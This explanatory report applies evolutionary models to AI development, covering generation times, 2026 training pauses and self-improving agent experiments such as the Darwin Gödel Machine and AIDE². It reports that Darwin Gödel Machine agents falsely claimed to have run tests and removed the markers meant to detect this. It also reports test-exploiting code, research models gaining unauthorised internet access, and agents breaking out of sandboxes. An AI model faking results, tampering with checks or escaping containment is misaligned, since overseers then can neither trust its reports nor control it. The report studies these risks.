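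Suppose that in the model only one variant in a hundred helps, which is about the share of beneficial mutations in dengue virus, and that the evaluator keeps the parent when no variant is better. With one variant per generation, the search term drops from 0.61 to 0.006, and agent-directed evolution is barely faster than Lamarckian evolution. With a hundred variants per generation, the term rises to about 0.46. Testing many poor guesses can therefore provide most of the benefit of guessing well, as long as the tests are reliable and take few resources.

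The Lamarckian advantage over Darwinian evolution also depends on the parameter values. Lo and Zhao prove that the Lamarckian rate is higher if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ). In their example this threshold is 0.078, just below the value of 0.1 they chose for λ. If the best fraction moved from 0.1 to 0.9, Δ would be 1.76, and learning would have to close 83 per cent of the gap in every generation to match selection. With the example's other settings unchanged, the Darwinian rate would then be 3.5, far above even the agent-directed rate of 0.82, because selection works very fast when the wrong behaviour is nearly fatal.

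The model also measures time in generations, not days, and a bacterium may divide every twenty minutes while a large AI model takes months to train. These objections leave a narrower claim, that inherited learning can avoid the long wait for a rare variant to spread if improvements are rare in a population and the old behaviour is a moderate handicap. Search can save even more time if the variants are good or the tests take few resources.

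### Adapting to the wrong target

All of this assumes that the evaluator correctly identifies the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao also work out what happens if it doesn't. Suppose the best fraction is still 0.6, but the evaluator favours variants closer to 0.5 and learning also moves towards 0.5.

By the evaluator's measure everything goes well. The lineage approaches 0.5 at the same rate of 0.82 as before, and after about six generations its measured regret has fallen to 1 per cent of where it started. Its true regret falls too at first, because 0.5 is closer to 0.6 than 0.4 was. But it settles at

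0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

which is a quarter of the original 0.081. More variants would only get the lineage to this point sooner. A worse target could do more harm than no adaptation at all. If the evaluator preferred 0.3, true regret would rise from 0.081 to 0.192 while the measured results kept improving.

Natural selection still favours the rare lineage at 0.6, because survival depends on the actual weather, not the evaluator. That lineage eventually takes over, and the population's regret then falls at a rate of 2 × 0.020, or 0.04. The correction is very slow, since a lineage that starts as one plant in 10,000 needs roughly 450 generations to reach half the population. It takes even longer when the evaluator's error is smaller, because a nearly correct rival is harder to outgrow.

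The correction also requires that somebody already behaves correctly. If all developers selected their AI systems with the same flawed test, there might be no better lineage to take over. The market is AI's closest equivalent to the weather in this model, but it may not select against the error, since a product can satisfy its customers while harming other people.

Pelleriti and colleagues found real cases of a misleading target. In their programming contests, the systems could see their scores on public tests, but the organisers had used separate, private tests for the final judging. On at least 30 per cent of the problems the researchers checked, two of the four systems did worse on the private tests despite better public scores. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

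Mathematics often allows a stronger check than a second set of tests. The researchers who used AlphaEvolve to improve the bound on omega recalculated their final result with exact fractions to make sure the improvement was not a rounding error. No such calculation exists for a trait such as honesty, so developers have to rely on further tests, which may share the faults of the first set.

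## How long an AI generation takes

In Lo and Zhao's example, agent-directed evolution takes about six generations to reduce regret to 1 per cent. An agent that rewrites code can complete six rounds of editing and testing in half a day, but six public releases of a chatbot take most of a year. To convert generations into calendar time, we have to know which lineage is evolving and how long each of its generations lasts.

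### Generation times in biology and AI

For animals, generation time is the average age at which parents have young. For bacteria, it is the time between divisions. For AI systems, it is the time it takes to produce variants, test them and keep some as the basis for the next round.

Richard Lenski started the best-known experiment in experimental evolution in 1988, with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold before the sugar runs out. That takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so a generation lasts 3.6 hours on average. A generation takes about 10 to 14 days for fruit flies in a warm laboratory and about 27 years for humans.

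*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured generation time for a scaffold. In the AIDE² system, one AI agent repeatedly rewrites another's code. The system produced 100 candidates in eight days, including the original, or one about every 1.9 hours. Only seven rewrites beat the best version so far, so the best version improved about once every 27 hours.

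The Chinese company DeepSeek has reported that training its V3 model from scratch took just under two months, and that turning V3 into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, took about 198 hours more, or eight days. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers. Neither figure includes preparing the data or testing the result, so the full cycles were longer.

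Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, lists the public release dates of models. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI released a new main version every 52 days on average, with gaps of 28 to 98 days. Anthropic released a new Opus model every 74 days on average between May 2025 and May 2026, with gaps of 42 to 111 days. Google took 154 days to go from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and another 93 to reach Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures leave out smaller models and special editions.

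| Lineage | What counts as one generation | Length | Number per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski's bacteria | One division | 3.6 hours | 2,400 |
| Fruit flies | Parent to offspring | 10–14 days | 26–36 |
| Humans | Parent to offspring | 27 years | 0.04 |
| Scaffold (AIDE²) | One candidate written and tested | 1.9 hours | 4,600 |
| Scaffold (AIDE²) | One accepted improvement | 27 hours | 320 |
| Weights (R1-Zero) | Further training, without testing | 8 days | At most 44 |
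| Training recipe (V3) | Training from scratch, without testing | Just under 2 months | At most 7 |
| Product line (OpenAI) | One main release to the next | 52 days | 7 |

By this count, an agent's code can go through generations faster than Lenski's bacteria, while large models trained from scratch take longer per generation than fruit flies. But a bacterial generation tests far more variants, because each of Lenski's populations grows to several hundred million cells each day, while AIDE² tried one candidate per round.

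### Releases and newly trained models

A company can release a new version without training a new model from scratch. It can train an existing model further, let it reason longer before answering, or change the scaffold around it. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, which the Chinese company Z.ai released 83 days apart, took the same amount of computation to train. This suggests both came from one expensive training run, though the estimates are rough.

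Anthropic's recent releases show how much release and pretraining schedules can differ. The company postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November 2026 until at least January 2027. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, points out that Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Release intervals can also be shorter than the time needed to make a model, because a company can work on several models at once. It can release them a month apart even if each took a year to develop. The interval between releases is then closer to the gap between siblings, who may be born two years apart, than to a human generation, which lasts 27 years.

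The best available model changes faster still, because several companies compete for first place. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically stays in first place for about seven weeks. Some of these changes involve no descent, since a new leader need not derive from another company's model.

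### Hendrycks's claim about speed

Hendrycks expects AI generations to become far shorter than any in the table. In his speculative story, AI systems have taken over AI development and modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Several generations then pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. He argues that evolution depends on the number of generations, not on how long they take.

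A hundred modifications an hour leaves 36 seconds for each, and a thousand leaves 3.6 seconds. A program can easily copy a file and change a line in that time, but selection also requires testing each modification. AIDE² produced about one candidate every two hours, so even a hundred tested candidates an hour would be roughly 190 times as fast.

More computers alone would not close this gap. With 190 times the hardware, the researchers could have tested 190 candidates at once, reaching a hundred candidates an hour. But all 190 would have had the same parent, so they would have formed one large generation rather than 190 short ones.

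Generations can be very short if the test is quick. A computer can score a list-sorting program in a fraction of a second, and a language model can write a small edit in a few seconds, so such a program could go through several generations in a minute. Hendrycks's claim is realistic for small programs like this.

His argument, however, is about agents that plan advertising campaigns and manage bank accounts. A company usually needs weeks or months to find out whether one such agent earns more than another. If competition between companies selects the agents, as Hendrycks expects, a generation can't be much shorter than the time it takes to find out which agents succeed. That time could shrink if the customers were also AI systems. In automated share trading, for example, a program can gain or lose money within a second.

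A million generations in an 80-year life, the low end of the range, would last 42 minutes each, less than three times as fast as a round of AIDE². A billion, the high end, would last 2.5 seconds each, too short to test anything complicated. Hendrycks's weaker claim, that the AI population could change radically within a year, doesn't require generations of a few minutes.

### Which stages could become shorter

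A typical development cycle has four stages: proposing a change, training the changed system, testing it and deciding whether to release it. Language models have already made it quick to propose changes to code. Srikanth and colleagues could afford a stronger model for proposing rewrites than for running the candidates, because testing each candidate cost much more than proposing it.

A scaffold edit has such a short cycle mainly because it needs no training. Changing the weights takes computing power, and Epoch AI estimates that the time companies spend training their largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Developers have used their additional chips mostly to train larger models, not to finish sooner.

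Epoch AI also expects this growth to stop, because a very long run ties a developer to old methods. It estimates that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, while better hardware adds a factor of 1.35, for a combined factor of about 4.05. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date. If it lasts L years, it must start L years earlier, with the methods and chips of that time. The result is then proportional to

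L × 4.05^(−L)

A longer run does more computation, but less efficiently. The expression is largest when L = 1/ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months), which matches Epoch AI's median estimate for the longest run worth doing. On current trends, companies would reach this limit around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029.

By the same formula, generations might later get shorter, because faster progress would make the methods chosen at the start of a run outdated sooner. If algorithms improved ninefold each year instead of threefold, the combined factor would be about 12, and the best length would fall to 4.8 months. Developers would still need enough chips to fit a large run into less time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A company whose own supply grew at that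 rate could in principle repeat a 90-day run in 36 days a year later, though it would probably train a larger model instead.

Testing is limited by chips in some cases and by time in others. Finding a rare failure takes many tests, but a developer with enough computers can run them all at once. A test of whether an agent stays reliable over three days of work takes three days unless the agent gets faster. As agents take on longer tasks, realistic tests will tend to take longer too. Each AIDE² candidate took two hours partly because the researchers chose to give every candidate a fixed budget for each test task.

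The last stage can take months. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it 117 days later. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of its lead by doing so. Safety work can also lengthen the earlier stages. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI introduced controls that increase the computing needed for parts of training by 20 per cent on average, according to Fortune (2026). With the same chips, those parts would take about 20 per cent longer.

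### What a partial speed-up achieves

Because some stages are harder to shorten than others, a large speed-up in one part of the cycle can have a modest effect on the whole. Let f be the fraction of the cycle that gets faster, and k the factor by which it does. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

The steps that don't get faster limit how much the whole cycle can speed up, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a cycle takes 12 weeks, and AI systems do 8 weeks of that work ten times faster. The 8 weeks shrink to 0.8, the other 4 stay the same, and the cycle now takes 4.8 weeks, for an overall speedup of 2.5 times. Even if the 8 weeks shrank to nothing, the remaining 4 would limit the speedup to 3 times.

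After the speed-up, the slow stages make up most of the cycle. Cutting a week of testing would have shortened the original cycle by 8 per cent, but it would shorten the new one by 21 per cent. Competing companies will therefore feel more pressure to cut testing and safety review as everything else gets faster. A fixed delay also has a larger effect on a faster cycle, since two extra weeks would lengthen the original by 17 per cent and the new one by 42 per cent.

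The formula assumes that the stages follow one another. If a company prepares the next model while it tests the current one, it can release models more often without shortening the time from any one model to its descendant.

### The training pauses of 2026

People can also slow the cycle on purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security in its research environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported.

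OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments at OpenAI's direction, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted without internet access. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half of OpenAI's average interval between releases.

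*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development but rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic put off pretraining a new model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, and the delay was still in force at the start of December. The company may extend it if it isn't satisfied by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check how long the delay really is because none of them saw the original schedule.

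Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The wait directly affects generation time by delaying when a new model can help produce its successor.

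Critics consider a 14-day wait per generation far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where people could no longer stop it. The waits would then add only 6 × 14 = 84 days even if all progress stopped during them, and progress would continue because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

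*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each estimate is the median of a wide range.

| Brake | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months, to the same two milestones |
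| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The last estimate is surprisingly low, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the same delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two assessments concern different effects of the delay. Six weeks can erase much of a company's lead over rivals but do little to postpone a dangerous capability, particularly if the rivals carry on.

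UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges smaller-scale research has continued and will offset part of the run's delay. With Epoch AI's combined factor of 4.05 a year, a run that starts six weeks later would be about 18 per cent more efficient. A pause in pretraining slows the longest AI generations but not the shortest. At the pace of AIDE², a research group could still test about 525 versions of an agent's code in six weeks.

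### Why generations per year predict little

The speed of evolution depends on two numbers:

change per year = gain per generation × generations per year

Hendrycks's argument about speed relies on AI generations being short, but less often changes in a shorter generation. In his history of web browsers, developers fix bugs every week, while larger changes take years. A company that split each yearly update into twelve monthly ones would have twelve times as many generations, but its product would not necessarily improve faster.

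The release dates and scores in Epoch AI's list allow a rough comparison of three companies:

| Series | Releases per year | Average gain per release | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 7.0 | 1.7 points | 12 points |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 | 4.9 | 3.0 points | 15 points |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 3.0 | 4.5 points | 13 points |

OpenAI released new versions more than twice as often as Google but improved at about the same yearly rate. All three companies are close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the best models since September 2024. The periods differ, and the margin of error on a single score is about nine points wide, so their ranking means little. Still, nobody could have predicted the yearly gains from the number of releases.

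Gain per generation can also fall while generation time stays the same. Lenski's bacteria became more than a third fitter than their ancestor in the first 2,000 generations, but the next 48,000 added only about as much again, leaving them about 70 per cent fitter. In the AIDE² run, two of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first six steps, and the other five were spread over the next 93. Seven rewrites are too few to establish a trend, but easy improvements often come first.

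Animal breeders have long had to weigh speed against accuracy. Dairy breeders used to wait until a bull's daughters produced milk before deciding whether to breed from him widely. They can now judge a young bull from his DNA, which is less reliable but saves years, so the genetic gain per year can be larger.

The breeder's equation shows when a faster but less reliable test would speed up improvement in AI. Suppose a developer spends 4 days training a set of variants and 10 days testing them, then keeps those that score 10 points above average. If the test is 60 per cent reliable, the gain is 6 points in 14 days, or 0.43 points a day. With a one-day test that is 30 per cent reliable, the gain is only 3 points, but in 5 days, or 0.6 points a day. If the one-day test were only 10 per cent reliable, the rate would fall to 0.2 points a day, less than half the rate with the 10-day test, even though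 each generation would be almost three times as fast.

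## Experiments in which AI agents rewrite their own code

An agent's scaffold can go through a generation in about two hours, and AI agents can now write the changes. Since 2025 researchers have run several experiments in which agents rewrite agents, and many people call the results self-improvement. The experiments have demonstrated only some of the different achievements that term covers.

### Four meanings of self-improvement

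An AI agent that writes software for a company might speed up the payroll program, which improves a product but leaves the agent unchanged. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices was a product in this sense. The company's agent might instead improve its own scaffold, for example by rewriting the tool it uses to search through files. It might change its own weights by choosing examples and training its network on them. Or it might design a new model, with its own architecture, data and training run, to replace itself.

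These four kinds of improvement have different consequences. A faster payroll program doesn't help the agent write the next program. A better search tool helps with that, but it doesn't make the agent's language model more capable. Training can do that, and a new model can also avoid the limits of the old architecture. In the terms used for lineages, the agent would be changing its scaffold, its weights or its training recipe.

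Recursive self-improvement requires that an agent's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements. To test this, researchers have to compare how well the improved agent and its predecessor produce improvements, because a higher score on ordinary tasks isn't enough to show it.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel.

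The machine starts with one part that deals with its environment, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, statements that it takes for granted. These describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and the quantity that the machine should maximise. That quantity might be all the reward it can expect from now until time T, when its life ends:

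u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The searcher tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs, looking for a proof that immediately switching to the new code gives a higher u than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine switches to the new code, which may replace the searcher as well.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching, so the value of waiting includes any better rewrite it may find later. To justify a rewrite that would make it slightly faster but delete its proof searcher, the machine would have to prove that this beats everything it could still discover. Schmidhuber shows that any rewrite that passes this test is the best available, given the machine's resources and its original way of searching.

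The requirement for proof also limits the machine. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some helpful rewrites may therefore have no proof, and the machine must ignore them, along with any whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber was not worried about unprovable rewrites, because he thought people could not do much with them either. But people often adopt changes without proof. For example, doctors prescribe drugs because they worked in trials, although nobody can derive the result from axioms.

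For agents built on language models, nobody can in practice prove that a change to the code will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a programming agent, which may help in one set-up but confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms for how a network with billions of weights responds to the tool, and nobody knows how to write them. Zhang and colleagues therefore test each change, much as natural selection acts on mutations that nobody has checked in advance. A test is weaker than a proof because it covers only the tasks that the tester chose.

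### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
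3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. Promising children go on to more tasks.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. Scores rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents developed better editing tools, ways of managing long inputs and a form of peer review. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from the code around it. Many of these features also helped when the researchers moved them to other models and benchmarks.

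The researchers deliberately made the first agent simple, which left easy improvements to find. They think language models have probably seen SWE-bench tasks in training. But the first agent used the same model as its descendants, so memorised answers alone can't explain the rise in scores.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system with parts removed to find out what made it work. In one version, the original agent made every edit, so the improved agents never rewrote any code. In another, they removed the archive, and each agent built on the version just before it. The full system performed better than either of these versions.

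Zhang and colleagues designed the system on the reasoning that rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at rewriting agents. The system outperformed the version with a fixed editor, which supports this reasoning. The result is evidence of recursive self-improvement because it suggests that better agents also made better edits, though they only had to edit better than a very basic agent.

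The archive helps because a change that lowers the score now may make a better change possible later, so an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to solve this problem. It rates an agent on its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Dairy breeders used the same principle when they judged a bull by his daughters' milk.

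People still control a large part of the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't alter its archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also found a way to raise its score without improving. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run software tests that they had not run, and the researchers used markers to detect these false claims. The Decoder reports that the system sometimes removed the markers, so the check found nothing wrong even though the problem remained.

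This is the same kind of failure as that of the sorting program that returned an empty list, but here the agent could edit part of the check itself. The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments and recorded every change. People can use the record to find a bad edit afterwards, but by then the system may already have made new agents from the one that made the edit.

### AIDE² and its hidden grades

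AIDE² selects agents using data that it hides from them. Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI built it from two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measurable goal, such as a more accurate model. It edits the code repeatedly, sees a public score for its attempts, and submits one solution after spending a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code of earlier research agents and the grades they received, then rewrites the best agent so far.

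The research agent's grade is its average score on data that it never sees:

g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T

Here T is the number of tasks and each r is the hidden score of the solution to one task. The tasks involve training models, solving optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. Every agent has the same budget, so none can raise its grade by using more resources. Hiding the data also made a difference, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

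In the eight-day run, the system accepted seven of 99 rewrites, which raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two more complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. Some of the rise in grades is probably luck, because the system keeps the highest of many noisy grades. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that were not used in selection.

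| Benchmark | Starting agent | Rewrite 47 | Rewrite 85 (final) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest problems) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (a weather model) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent improved on the starting agent everywhere, so the gains were not just luck or overfitting to the selection tasks. Its lead over the human-built agent is less certain. The lead is nearly eight times its standard error on ALE-Bench, but only about the size of the standard error on MLE-Bench and much smaller than the standard error on FML-Bench. The weather result comes from one task and three runs, but both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the weather model in all three. The starting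 agent and the human-built agent each found something comparable at most once.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an announcement by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system of that name, had suggested that self-improving agents could soon outperform hand-designed ones. The AIDE² results support this for contest problems and perhaps for weather models. On the other two benchmarks, it is safer to say that the evolved agent matched the human-built one.

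### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it produced in a run could descend from one early draft. The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites. Every five steps, it also develops the best solution so far in a different style. Although the outer loop bred new agents only from its single best one, it produced an agent that maintains several lines of descent.

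The final agent also reads a short summary of its earlier work instead of the full history. Its prompts are about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, which leaves more of a fixed budget for further attempts. If at least 15 per cent of its attempts have bugs, it adds up to three recent error messages to the prompt.

Some of the inherited code does nothing useful. One rewrite added a rule intended to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks, it never changed the agent's choice. The rule survived because it was bundled with other changes, much as a neutral gene can spread because it is next to a useful one. The researchers don't know which other parts of the final agent matter.

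Another inherited change affected the grading. For one task, the script that calculated the hidden score crashed on every test case if a single case failed. The final agent includes a patch that prevents this, and Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The patch does seem to be a real repair, though it may have raised the grade a little. It also means that an agent's code could affect a grade it was not supposed to be able to influence, so a harmful edit could have changed the grade too.

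### Less exploitation of tests

The researchers also measured how often each agent gained a high score without doing useful work. They asked the agents to speed up small pieces of graphics-chip code, scored each piece on its own, and then put the new code into programs that train real models. They counted a result as exploitation if the code was at least slightly faster on its own but, in the real program, either crashed or kept less than half of that speed-up.

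The starting agent's code failed in this way in 21 of 38 cases (55 per cent). The rate fell to 39 per cent after rewrite 47 and to 32 per cent (12 cases) for the final agent. The human-built agent's rate was 39 per cent, a difference of three cases from the final agent.

Nobody had selected for this trait directly, so it is a correlated response, like the aggression of hens bred for their eggs, although this change was welcome. It probably arose because the hidden grades penalised solutions that worked only on public data. Whenever the final agent asks the language model for code, it also reminds the model that hidden data will decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites caused the improvement. The measure is also weak evidence of dishonesty, since an agent can write code that performs well only in isolation without meaning to mislead anyone.

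### Better scaffolds with stronger models

During selection, the research agents all used Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model. The final scaffold also helped stronger models on ALE-Bench. Gemini 3 Flash, given a larger budget, scored 1,858 on that benchmark with the final scaffold, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original one. The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller, and Fable 5's scores with the two scaffolds were within one standard error of each other.

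Even with a strong model, a better scaffold can greatly improve results on some tasks. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, a system in which only the agent's memory evolves. A separate, unchanging agent studies failures and proposes repairs to the stored skills, the record of progress, the rules for choosing skills or the checks on completed work. The system accepts a repair only if it fixes the original failures without harming results on other tasks.

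Recuris raised success rates in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark. Claude Opus 5's success rate on a set of retail tasks, for example, rose from 72.4 to 87.9 per cent. Yu and colleagues compared each model with and without the whole memory system, so these figures combine the effects of what people designed and what the system later added.

### Testing the improved agent as an improver

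AIDE² resembles ordinary breeding in that the same human-built agent did all the rewriting throughout the eight-day run. Each accepted research agent became the starting point for the next rewrite, but none took over the rewriting. The run therefore shows repeated improvement, but it can't show whether the improved agents would be better at making further improvements.

In a separate experiment, which they call the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues gave the rewriter's job either to the agent from rewrite 47 or to the human-built agent. Each rewriter worked to improve the same research agent over 50 steps, and the researchers ran each arrangement three times. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 with the evolved rewriter and 0.782 with the human-built one.

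The evolved rewriter reached that level after about 20 steps, and the human-built one after about 40. Three runs of each are too few to tell whether the evolved rewriter is faster, because the inner agent's search varies from run to run, its grade is noisy, and a rewrite that wins by luck becomes the parent of all later ones. The researchers could not afford more runs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a more favourable result than AIDE², but on a much easier test. Its improved agents had to be better at editing than a deliberately simple agent, while AIDE²'s agent had to outdo one that people had refined for two years. Together, the experiments suggest that self-improvement can lead to further self-improvement at first, and that nobody has yet shown this continuing once the improver is already good.

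### Choosing changes without scoring them

Both systems need many tests, which take most of the time. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could decide which changes to keep without testing its performance. Their system, ELITE, looks for weaknesses in the agent's own code and proposes seven improvements. It applies each one separately to the same parent version, then discards versions that fail basic checks, such as whether the program runs.

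ELITE next reads the code of the working versions. It decides which changes would work well together, which overlap and which conflict, and writes one new agent that combines compatible changes. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes a stricter set of basic checks. Nobody measures how well it solves tasks until the whole process is over.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent and language model. The two Gödel Machines selected agents by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

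| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 |

The two systems that used scores did slightly better on the tasks used for selection but hardly improved on the others. In another version of ELITE, the researchers scored the seven separate improvements and kept the best one. It reached 91.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than ordinary ELITE on the other two benchmarks. These results fit Lo and Zhao's model, in which a search can keep improving by its own measure while moving towards the wrong target. The broad pattern was the same with a second language model. However, the researchers used only a small subset of each benchmark, and some comparisons rest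 on a single run.

ELITE still uses some selection. Its basic checks remove variants that can't function but don't rank the rest, much as lethal mutations kill embryos early. When Ren and colleagues turned the checks off, the final agents scored below the starting agent on all three benchmarks. The language model also chooses which changes to combine by reasoning about what should work, as Turing's experimenter would.

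This judgement is useful but unreliable. Ren and colleagues later scored the first set of seven versions from one run. Six scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent, and one scored 3.3 per cent. The combined agent scored 81.7 per cent, so ELITE had built a good agent but had not found the best one. Two later updates lowered the score, and ELITE had no way to detect the drops.

### Do the improvements level off?

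That same run illustrates a common pattern. The first accepted update raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent, and the other four together added only 5.0 points. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, explain why gains have to shrink if there is a fixed ceiling. If the score starts at V₀ and can't exceed B, the gains η from successive rounds satisfy

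η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

Almost every benchmark has a top score, so almost every measured improvement must level off eventually. For example, an agent that starts at 0.6 on a scale that ends at 1 can gain 0.05 at most eight times. This leveling off does not show whether the agent's underlying ability has a limit.

To explain what limits this kind of self-improvement, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the language model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop. Better tools let the craftsman do more without making his hands more skilful. For example, an agent might write a script that tests its changes in isolation and keep it for later use. It could then check changes it couldn't check before, even though its weights were the same.

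If scaffolds can expand what an agent can do in this way, gains might continue for a long time before they reach the model's limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues treat both the expansion and the limit as assumptions. They also conclude that an agent that rewrites its own scaffold between safety assessments could gain abilities that nobody examines, because AI companies mostly schedule new assessments around training.

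In one experiment, agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 software faults. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain in the best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 over the three rounds of revision. The experiment doesn't establish why the gains levelled off, because the average includes tasks the agent had already solved, where no gain was possible, and the unsolved tasks were harder. The agents also revised their answers and not their scaffolds, so the experiment measures improvement in their output rather than in the agents themselves.

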